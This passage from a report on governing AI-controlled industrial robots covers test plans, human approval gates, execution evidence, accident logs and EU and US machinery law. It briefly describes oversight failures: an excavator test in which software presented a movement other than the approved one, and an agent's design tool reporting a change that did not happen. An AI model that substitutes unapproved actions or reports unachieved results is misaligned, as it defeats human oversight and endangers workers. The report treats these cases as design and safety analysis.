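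Purely random timing can miss short but awkward moments. If the casting touches the inspection fixture for only the last 0.3 seconds of lowering, 100 random withdrawals would hit that moment three times on average, with a 5% chance of missing it entirely. A better test plan chooses random points within each phase and adds extra tests around the moments of contact and release.

Sixty withdrawals in each of the six phases would take three hours at 30 seconds each. Even if every exit were correct, the failure rate in any one phase could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/n rule for trials with no failures. Reducing that limit to 1% would take 300 withdrawals per phase, or 15 hours. That is practical for a new cell but probably not after every software update, so plants need to decide which updates require the full test. Some tests should also cut the network connection or trigger a safety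 stop during the exit, because engineers are most likely to have overlooked those combinations.

### What people can realistically approve

A person can make a useful decision only if they have time to look at the situation and there is something in it they can judge. In the housings cell, an operator who took ten seconds to approve each of the 2,880 daily cycles would spend eight hours a day on approvals, and most people would soon stop looking carefully. Approval works better for a whole batch or for something unusual.

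| Decision | Time available | What a person can judge | Sensible approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a new kind of part | Hours or days | Weight, sharp edges, suitable gripper | Safety engineer, in advance |
| Starting a batch | Minutes | Correct parts, empty tray, correct tool | Operator |
| Retrying after a failed pick, with the arm at rest | Seconds to minutes | Whether something is jammed or damaged | Operator |
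| Choosing an exit with a load in the air | A few seconds | Very little about load and stopping distance | Engineer, in advance |
| Carrying out the next chunk of movement | Under a second | Almost nothing | None; software limits apply |

Qin and colleagues tested an approval gate for risky actions in a shared workspace. The layer blocked every unapproved request with the gate and let every one through without it. This confirms that the gate works, but a random number generator supplied the approvals, so the test didn't measure how well people decide. In a worked example in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a supervisor approves the opening of a kitchen cabinet after 1.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time to find out why the robot needs it open.

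An approval also has to apply to one particular action. In another excavator test, the software presented a different movement from the approved one. That movement passed the ordinary checks, and only the controller that had tied the approval to a specific movement rejected it. An approval should also lapse if the scene changes, for example if an operator approves a retry after looking at a camera image and a colleague then moves the bin. If nobody answers a request, the robot should remain at rest, which is a good reason to request approval before it lifts the part.

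People should still be able to interrupt the robot at any time. Stopping it requires much less knowledge than approving a movement, because an operator who sees something odd doesn't need to know the cause.

### Must a robot always make the same decision?

The Digital Twin Consortium is an industry group that promotes digital twins, software models kept in sync with real equipment. In February 2026 its members published ten laws for industrial AI agents. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* that the first law requires "deterministic validated actions given identical operational states" because regulators and accident investigators need to reproduce a decision. The document is a manifesto and reports no experiments.

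This requirement is hard to meet if it applies to the AI model itself, because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and VLAs such as π0 start each chunk of movements from random numbers. Engineers can use the same random numbers each time, but rounding can still differ between processors or when a cloud server handles several requests together. Outputs can also change if the supplier replaces the model.

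A physical machine is rarely in exactly the same state twice. In the excavator simulation, the machine's position always changed slightly between approval and the start of a delayed movement, by up to 0.0033 radians, or about a fifth of a degree. A rule requiring an identical state would have rejected all 52 delayed movements. The controller instead accepted differences within a set tolerance.

Determinism wouldn't make a model safe either, because the model would still make mistakes and would repeat them exactly. This would help engineers find the fault, but it wouldn't prevent injuries to workers.

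The demand makes much more sense for the software that checks the model's proposals. Given the same recorded state, request and rules, a policy check should always return the same verdict, and ordinary software can do this. The manifesto allows this reading because it also requires a separate validation step between an agent's recommendation and its execution. A planner could then suggest different ways to empty a bin on different days, as long as the same rules applied to each suggestion. Every action the rules allow would have to be safe for people, including unusual actions that the planner rarely proposes.

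### Evidence that an action had its intended result

A permitted action can run to completion without having its intended effect. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in engineering software. In its example, an AI agent has to widen the channels in a battery's metal cooling plate to 1.6 millimetres. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. Even if the file contains the new width, a later simulation might use the old design and produce a convincing report about the wrong plate.

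Their framework therefore separates several questions that a success message tends to blur. Did the tool run? What actually changed? Is there enough evidence to judge the result, and does that evidence show a pass? In one test with the fluid simulator OpenFOAM, the evidence was complete and the design failed. The framework's rule for combining facts is simple:

- If a check has confirmed a violation, the result fails.
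- If there is no confirmed violation but a required fact is missing, the result stays unresolved.
- The result passes only if there are no violations, no required facts are missing, and the other conditions for approval hold.

The intended result is that the heavy casting is seated properly in the inspection fixture, but "the gripper opened at the target position" shows only that the robot completed its action. Contact switches in the fixture and a weight reading showing that the gripper is empty would be good evidence that the casting is seated. If one switch doesn't respond, the robot should wait instead of reporting success.

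The evidence should also come from something other than the equipment that guided the movement. If a misaligned camera guided the arm to the wrong place, images from the same camera may well show the casting in the right place. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem when two simulation reports share one faulty model of the plate's geometry.

The paper's tests used engineering software and did not cover physical safety certification. The paper reports no hazardous approvals in 29 cases, but it states that this result measures whether the software followed its specification and is not a safety probability. It also reports a fault in its own checking software, which reported a match despite a fact in the data that ruled it out. Before relying on their checks, plants should test them with deliberately misplaced parts.

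### What accident investigators need

If the arm hits the hand of a worker reaching for a fallen casting, investigators will want to know whether the safety channel detected the hand, which software commanded the movement, and whether the robot still had permission to make it. They can't learn this from a transcript of the planner's messages.

| Record | What it should contain | What investigators can establish |
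|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | One clock reference for the planner, robot, cameras and safety controller | Which event came first |
| Sensor data | The images the model received, their capture times, joint positions and forces | What the software could have known |
| Model version | Model, adapter, settings, calibration and random starting numbers | Whether engineers can reproduce the decision |
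| Commands | What the model proposed, what each later program changed, and what the motors did | Where the dangerous movement came from |
| Permissions | Who granted them, their numbers and limits, and when withdrawal was sent and received | Whether the robot was allowed to act |
| Safety-channel state | Scanner and light-curtain signals, stop outputs, resets and any disabled protection | Whether protection worked and when |

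Clock synchronisation is easy to neglect. If an arm moves at 1 metre per second and two clocks differ by 0.1 seconds, investigators can misjudge its position by 10 centimetres. The same clock difference could reverse the apparent order of a person's hand entering the arm's workspace and the arm starting to move.

A log should include both proposed and executed commands, because smoothing software and safety filters change the movement before it reaches the motors. With only the VLA's output on record, investigators could blame the model for an error in the smoothing, or miss a filter that failed to intervene. The log in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* covers requests, decisions, movement data, alerts and human interventions, but its description doesn't separately list the state of the safety channel. An industrial plant should log that state too, through a read-only connection to the safety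 controller.

Storing everything at full quality is expensive, but less than it may seem. A VLA that runs twice a second with two cameras uses four images a second. At 640 by 480 pixels, uncompressed images take up about 13 gigabytes an hour, or 320 gigabytes a day. A plant could keep the last few hours in full, save them permanently after any injury, near miss or safety stop, and keep smaller compressed images for longer. Compression changes the pixels slightly, so a model might respond differently to the compressed copy.

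The recorder also has to survive the accident. It needs its own backup power, since a safety stop may cut the supply, and it should send copies to a machine that the robot's software can't alter. Even a tamper-evident log like Omega's can't restore data nobody recorded. In the permission tests of *EmbodiedGovBench*, the three planners without a governance layer completed every task but recorded no permission decisions.

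van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want logs to show why an agent chose an action and which alternatives it considered. A language model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced the choice, and a VLA usually gives none. Investigators can learn more by running the same model again on the recorded images, then removing the hand from the image and seeing whether the command changes. They need the exact model for this. If it ran in a supplier's cloud, the supplier may have retired it by the time they ask, so the plant's contract should require the supplier to keep every version for as long as the plant keeps its records.

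## What law and standards require, and who must prove it

Before a robot cell can go into use in the European Union, somebody has to declare that it is safe and accept legal responsibility for that declaration. For the cell that packs housings, this is usually the integrator. To support the declaration, the integrator carries out a conformity assessment, identifying the hazards and showing how the design deals with each one. The integrator also attaches the CE marking, which indicates that the machine meets EU requirements. Manufacturers of most machines may do all of this themselves. For some products, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved, also has to check the evidence.

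AI complicates matters because two EU laws deal with it, and in July 2026 legislators changed how those laws fit together.

### Which rules apply, and when

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive without a transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG.

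The other law is the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act that leaves the detailed requirements to the law for each sector. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the national governments can block but not rewrite. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

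Machinery law doesn't ignore AI in the meantime. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the regulation's health and safety requirements still apply in full. Several of them concern problems that AI-controlled robots are likely to have:

- A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, which matters for any robot that depends on a cloud planner.
- Nothing the machine is holding may fall or fly out, so the integrator has to plan for a casting that is in the air when permission ends.
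- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- The controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks.

These requirements are mandatory, but they describe results and don't set tests or failure rates. Manufacturers usually show they comply by following harmonised standards, which are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

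The standards still have gaps for AI. According to April draft minutes from the European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers had almost finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new regulation. The Commission planned to restrict the use of these standards where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as AI safety. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

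If a manufacturer can't fully meet a requirement with the current state of the art, the regulation only requires it to come as close as possible. This could matter for two-legged robots, which fall when they lose power. But manufacturers must also eliminate hazards through design first, so an authority could reasonably ask why a wheeled robot wouldn't be suitable.

### When AI counts as a safety component

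EU law treats AI meant to automate a job, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA) that packs housings, very differently from AI meant to protect people, such as a camera model that stops the arm when it detects a hand.

Under the AI Act's new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, performance or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA could therefore count as a safety component, because a bad command can swing an arm at someone. The integrator can argue that the VLA's failure endangers nobody only if independent protection, such as a light curtain, reliably stops the arm first.

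High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs a third-party assessment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the products that may need one in two groups. Products in Part A always need a notified body, while those in Part B need one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement. Portable chainsaws and some metal presses are in Part B, but industrial robots are in neither group. A VLA without a safety function will therefore probably stay outside the high-risk rules even after August 2028, and the integrator can assess the cell without a notified body.

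Part A does include machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, if their behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving".

| System | Does it perform a safety function? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that chooses the next step | No | Manufacturer |
| VLA in a cell with a certified light curtain | No | Manufacturer |
| Light curtain, sold separately | Yes | Manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
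| Camera model that stops the arm and keeps learning in use | Yes | Notified body |
| Camera model that stops the arm and has fixed weights | Yes | Disputed |

A maker of ordinary light curtains can face a stricter procedure than an integrator who uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model to control a robot arm. This makes some sense because people's safety depends on the light curtain, but it becomes a problem if the integrator overestimates what the light curtain can prevent.

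### Can a model with fixed weights be "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most models stop learning after deployment, but argues that a model trained beforehand can still count as self-evolving if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from a broad reading. Gowling WLG goes further, concluding that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body.

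The regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour. These phrases suggest a machine that changes after its sale, so the narrow reading fits the wording better. The broad reading fits the purpose of Part A better, because legislators created it for seriously risky products that, for example, lack harmonised standards or have risks that are hard to assess with existing methods. Both problems apply to a fixed model that fails to detect a crouching worker.

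Official guidance hasn't settled this. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first four chapters of a guide to the regulation on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. These chapters do not cover AI safety functions, because the drafters had not fully agreed on that text in October. The guide will not be legally binding.

The dispute may make little practical difference at first for a detector sold separately. Even if fixed weights keep it out of Part A, it would probably be in Part B as a device that detects people. Its maker could then avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all of its AI risks, and those aren't available yet. The dispute matters more for a detector that an integrator develops and builds into its own cell. On the narrow reading, that detector might be in neither part,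 and the integrator could approve it without a notified body. An integrator planning such a cell for early 2027 would still be wise to involve one.

The same term affects some requirements beyond safety functions. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If a VLA counts as self-evolving, its integrator must define that space and keep the arm inside it. Doing so is good practice for a VLA with fixed weights too.

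### The arguments over moving machinery out of the AI Act

Legislators mainly wanted to avoid duplication. An anti-collision system on an industrial truck would have fallen under both laws, and its maker might have had to assess the same device twice. EUROGIP notes that one assessment should in principle be enough under the new arrangement. Machinery specialists also know more about guards, braking and stability, which determine what happens when a model makes a mistake. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

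Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues on workers' behalf that voluntary standards can't replace legal protection. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article objects that the AI Act has binding obligations on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent ones for AI. It calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo".

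The article overstates what workers lose during those two years. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the omnibus postponed them until August 2028 for other products too, including medical devices. If the Commission finishes the delegated act on time, machinery will have its AI requirements by the same date. The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for cybersecurity and for documenting how a manufacturer developed and tested some sensor-controlled safety systems.

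But the article has a good point about records. The regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year, but only to prove conformity to an authority that asks. It gives the forklift driver and the safety representative no right to see the data.

The list of rules that the delegated act must reflect covers the technical requirements for high-risk AI, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but it omits two other important rules in the AI Act. One requires a model supplier and the company building a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. The other requires employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The Commission doesn't have to carry over either rule, so integrators will need to negotiate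 access to information, and workers will have to rely on other employment law.

Consumers also have an interest in the delegated act, because the Machinery Regulation covers machines for private use, such as robot lawnmowers. It matters even more to them that the act is thorough and on time, because a family can't negotiate with a model supplier or ask a safety representative to investigate a near miss.

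### Adding a VLA to an existing cell

Suppose a plant has used an arm with a fixed program, behind a fence and a light curtain, since 2022. In March 2027, an integrator replaces the program with a VLA. If this is a "substantial modification", the integrator takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. The European Union's definition has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
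2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The machine therefore needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The first condition holds because the original manufacturer planned for a fixed program. The second almost certainly holds too, because the VLA can send the arm anywhere within its reach instead of along the old program's single path, and can pick up objects that nobody assessed.

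The third depends on the cell. If the fence and light curtain already protect people from the arm at its full reach and speed, the integrator may not need to add anything, and the modification isn't substantial. But if the old layout was safe only because the program kept the arm in one corner, the integrator has to add protection, such as a scanner, and reprogram the safety controller, which makes the modification substantial.

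This test gives integrators an incentive to overlook hazards, because an integrator who misses one will conclude that the cell needs no new protection and that the manufacturer's duties therefore don't apply. The integrator should write down the risk assessment whatever the result, and the plant should ask to see it. As the employer, the plant also remains responsible for its workers' safety.

If the modification is substantial, the integrator must carry out a new conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach a CE marking and keep the file for at least ten years. The integrator doesn't need a notified body as long as the light curtain still provides the protection. If a camera model that learns in use replaces the light curtain, a notified body must assess that system. For a single cell, the most natural procedure may be unit verification, in which the notified body examines that particular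 installation.

A completely new cell is simpler because the integrator is its manufacturer from the start. The arm usually arrives as "partly completed machinery", which can't perform a specific job until somebody builds it into a cell.

| Party | What the law requires it to document | What the others also need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Risks, design, tests and assembly instructions for the arm | Stopping distances with different loads, limits on outside commands |
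| Integrator | Risk assessment, design, test results, instructions and declaration for the cell | Permitted parts and tools, tested combinations of software |
| Model supplier | Usually nothing under machinery law if the model has no safety function | Version, known failures, test results, notice of updates |
| Plant operator | Workplace risk assessment and accident records under national law | Changes to layout, staffing and parts |

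The model supplier's row is the weak point because machinery law gives the integrator little power to demand information about the supplier's model. The integrator still has to explain the risks of a cell whose behaviour comes largely from that model. It therefore has to secure a contractual right to the information before buying the model, because the supplier has less reason to cooperate afterwards.

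### When the supplier updates the weights

Four months later, the supplier releases new weights. The same three conditions apply, but the integrator can prepare for this change. If its risk assessment already covers updates within certain limits, an update that stays within them is a planned change and therefore not a substantial modification.

The regulation doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. A plan that allowed the installation of "any future version" would be poor, because nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. A better plan would fix the permitted parts, maximum speed and workspace, and list the tests each version must pass.

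Without a plan, much depends on what the new weights let the robot do. A version that packs housings more smoothly within the same limits will rarely need new guards. If the new version can lift heavier parts, however, the arm's stopping distance may increase, and the cell would then need another scanner and new safety controller settings.

Whoever carries out the modification takes on the legal duties. A supplier that installs new weights on 40 robots overnight could become the manufacturer of 40 modified cells if the changes are substantial. This is a good reason for suppliers to let each plant decide when to install an update, and for the contract to name the person who approves it.

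Even a minor update can make the robot perform worse. The regulation doesn't list tests for each kind of change, but the integrator and the plant could reasonably divide them as follows.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights within the same limits | Task trials, black and frozen cameras, frequency of safety stops | Stopping distances, position of the light curtain |
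| New smoothing software or safety filter | All of the above, speed and acceleration limits, withdrawal of permission | Position of the light curtain |
| New gripper or heavier part | Stopping distances, grip after a power failure, contact forces, task trials | Failure rates of the emergency-stop hardware |
| New safety settings | Every safety function that uses them | Identity of the model |

One robot can complete 1,000 task trials overnight. That is enough to detect a clearly worse model, but far too few to show that a model is safe without a light curtain.

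### Software records and cybersecurity

The Machinery Regulation requires part of this change control. A machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information available at all times, and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. For safety software, it must keep a log of uploaded versions for five years after each upload. A VLA without a safety function may not count as safety software, so the plant should record its versions too. Attestation would be a strong way to identify the installed software, although the regulation doesn't require it.

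The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) covers the security of products with digital elements, such as network-connected robot controllers. A feature update can count as a substantial modification under the Act's own definition if it gives attackers more ways in, for example through a new type of input, even if the company delivers it with a security fix.

An update can therefore be substantial under one law and not the other. Suppose a new version lets workers give the robot spoken instructions through their phones. The arm, its speed and its guards stay the same, so the change may be minor under machinery law. But anyone who gets access to one of those phones might now be able to instruct the robot, which could make the change substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act.

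As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, almost 11 months after the Machinery Regulation and its cybersecurity requirements. In many of the position papers sent to the European Commission, respondents asked it to delay the machinery requirements until the two laws matched. In April 2026, the Commission expected no delay. Standards bodies were working on EN 50742, a harmonised standard for these requirements, and hoped to publish it in October. If harmonised standards don't fully cover the cybersecurity requirements, manufacturers may need a notified body to assess some products that they could otherwise assess themselves.

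A certificate issued under the 2006 directive remains valid until it expires, and a company can add a supplementary certificate that covers just the new cybersecurity or AI requirements. This should save money, but the notified body still has to consider how the AI affects the parts it approved earlier.

### The American approach

The United States has no federal equivalent of the CE procedure for a robot cell. The main robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the American version of ISO 10218:2025 and is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on machine guarding and isolating power during maintenance apply to them. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and inspectors can use a standard such as R15.06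 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

American law puts most of the responsibility on the employer who uses the robot, and authorities often examine a robot cell only after a complaint or an injury. Trying a new AI model is easier under this system because nobody has to decide first whether the model is "self-evolving". But the employer may know less about the model than anyone else involved. A plant can reduce this problem by making the integrator follow R15.06 and provide much the same technical file that EU law would require.

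CISA's December 2025 guidance is also voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It covers safety decisions, cloud access and fallbacks, and advises operators to keep people involved in overseeing AI. This is also good advice for a factory that packs plastic housings, even though such a factory may not be critical infrastructure.

The recommendation on human involvement needs to be applied carefully, because nobody can review every movement of a VLA. A plant that sends a supervisor many approval requests might appear to follow the guidance but gain very little safety.

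### Reporting accidents

If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine doesn't meet the European Union's requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must immediately inform the national authorities. This duty depends on a defect rather than an injury, so a frozen camera that sends an arm towards a worker could trigger it even if the light curtain stops the arm in time. An injury involving a machine that appears to meet every requirement might not trigger it. Employers separately report serious workplace accidents under national law.

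By August 2028, the delegated act must also reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. These rules concern high-risk AI, so they may apply to a learned person detector but not to the VLA that moved the arm, even though investigators would often want to know about both.

American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The deadlines are the same whether a person, a fixed program or a VLA was in control. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, has also required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

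None of this guarantees useful statistics about AI. A contractor studying machinery accidents for the European Commission found that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and could not use the European Injury Database because its structure was incompatible. People at the April meeting stressed that investigators need to establish the root cause of each accident, including whether the machine was at fault. Data that leave this unclear are unlikely to show whether a VLA chose the movement, let alone which version. National authorities could improve the data cheaply by adding fields to accident forms for the model, its version and the date of its last update.

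### Are the existing rules enough?

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules are insufficient for AI in physical machines. The opposing view is that robots have worked near people for years under current law, which requires manufacturers to control hazards regardless of their cause. A worker needs the same protection from a robot arm whether its dangerous movement comes from a vision-language-action model or a programming error.

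The opposing view is largely right for an arm that a certified safety channel can always stop. The integrator already has to assess the cell, calculate stopping distances and use reliable safety equipment. Certifying the VLA as well would cost money and might distract from more important questions, such as whether the light curtain is far enough from the arm. The certification of Mantis Robotics' fenceless arm suggests that current rules can accommodate new kinds of sensing, as long as someone can specify and test them.

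The criticism is much stronger when a plant depends on a learned model to detect people or keep a humanoid upright. Authorities haven't agreed which of these models must be assessed by a notified body, and the notified bodies lack complete standards to test them against. A supplier with few duties under machinery law can also change the behaviour of hundreds of robot cells in one night through a remote update.

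The delegated act could solve some of these problems if it sets clear requirements for learned safety functions and for updates to them. It would do much less for a VLA that has no safety function, because the high-risk rules will probably not apply to it. Protection in cells that use such a VLA will still depend on the integrator's own risk assessment, which in most cases no outside body has to check before the robot starts work.
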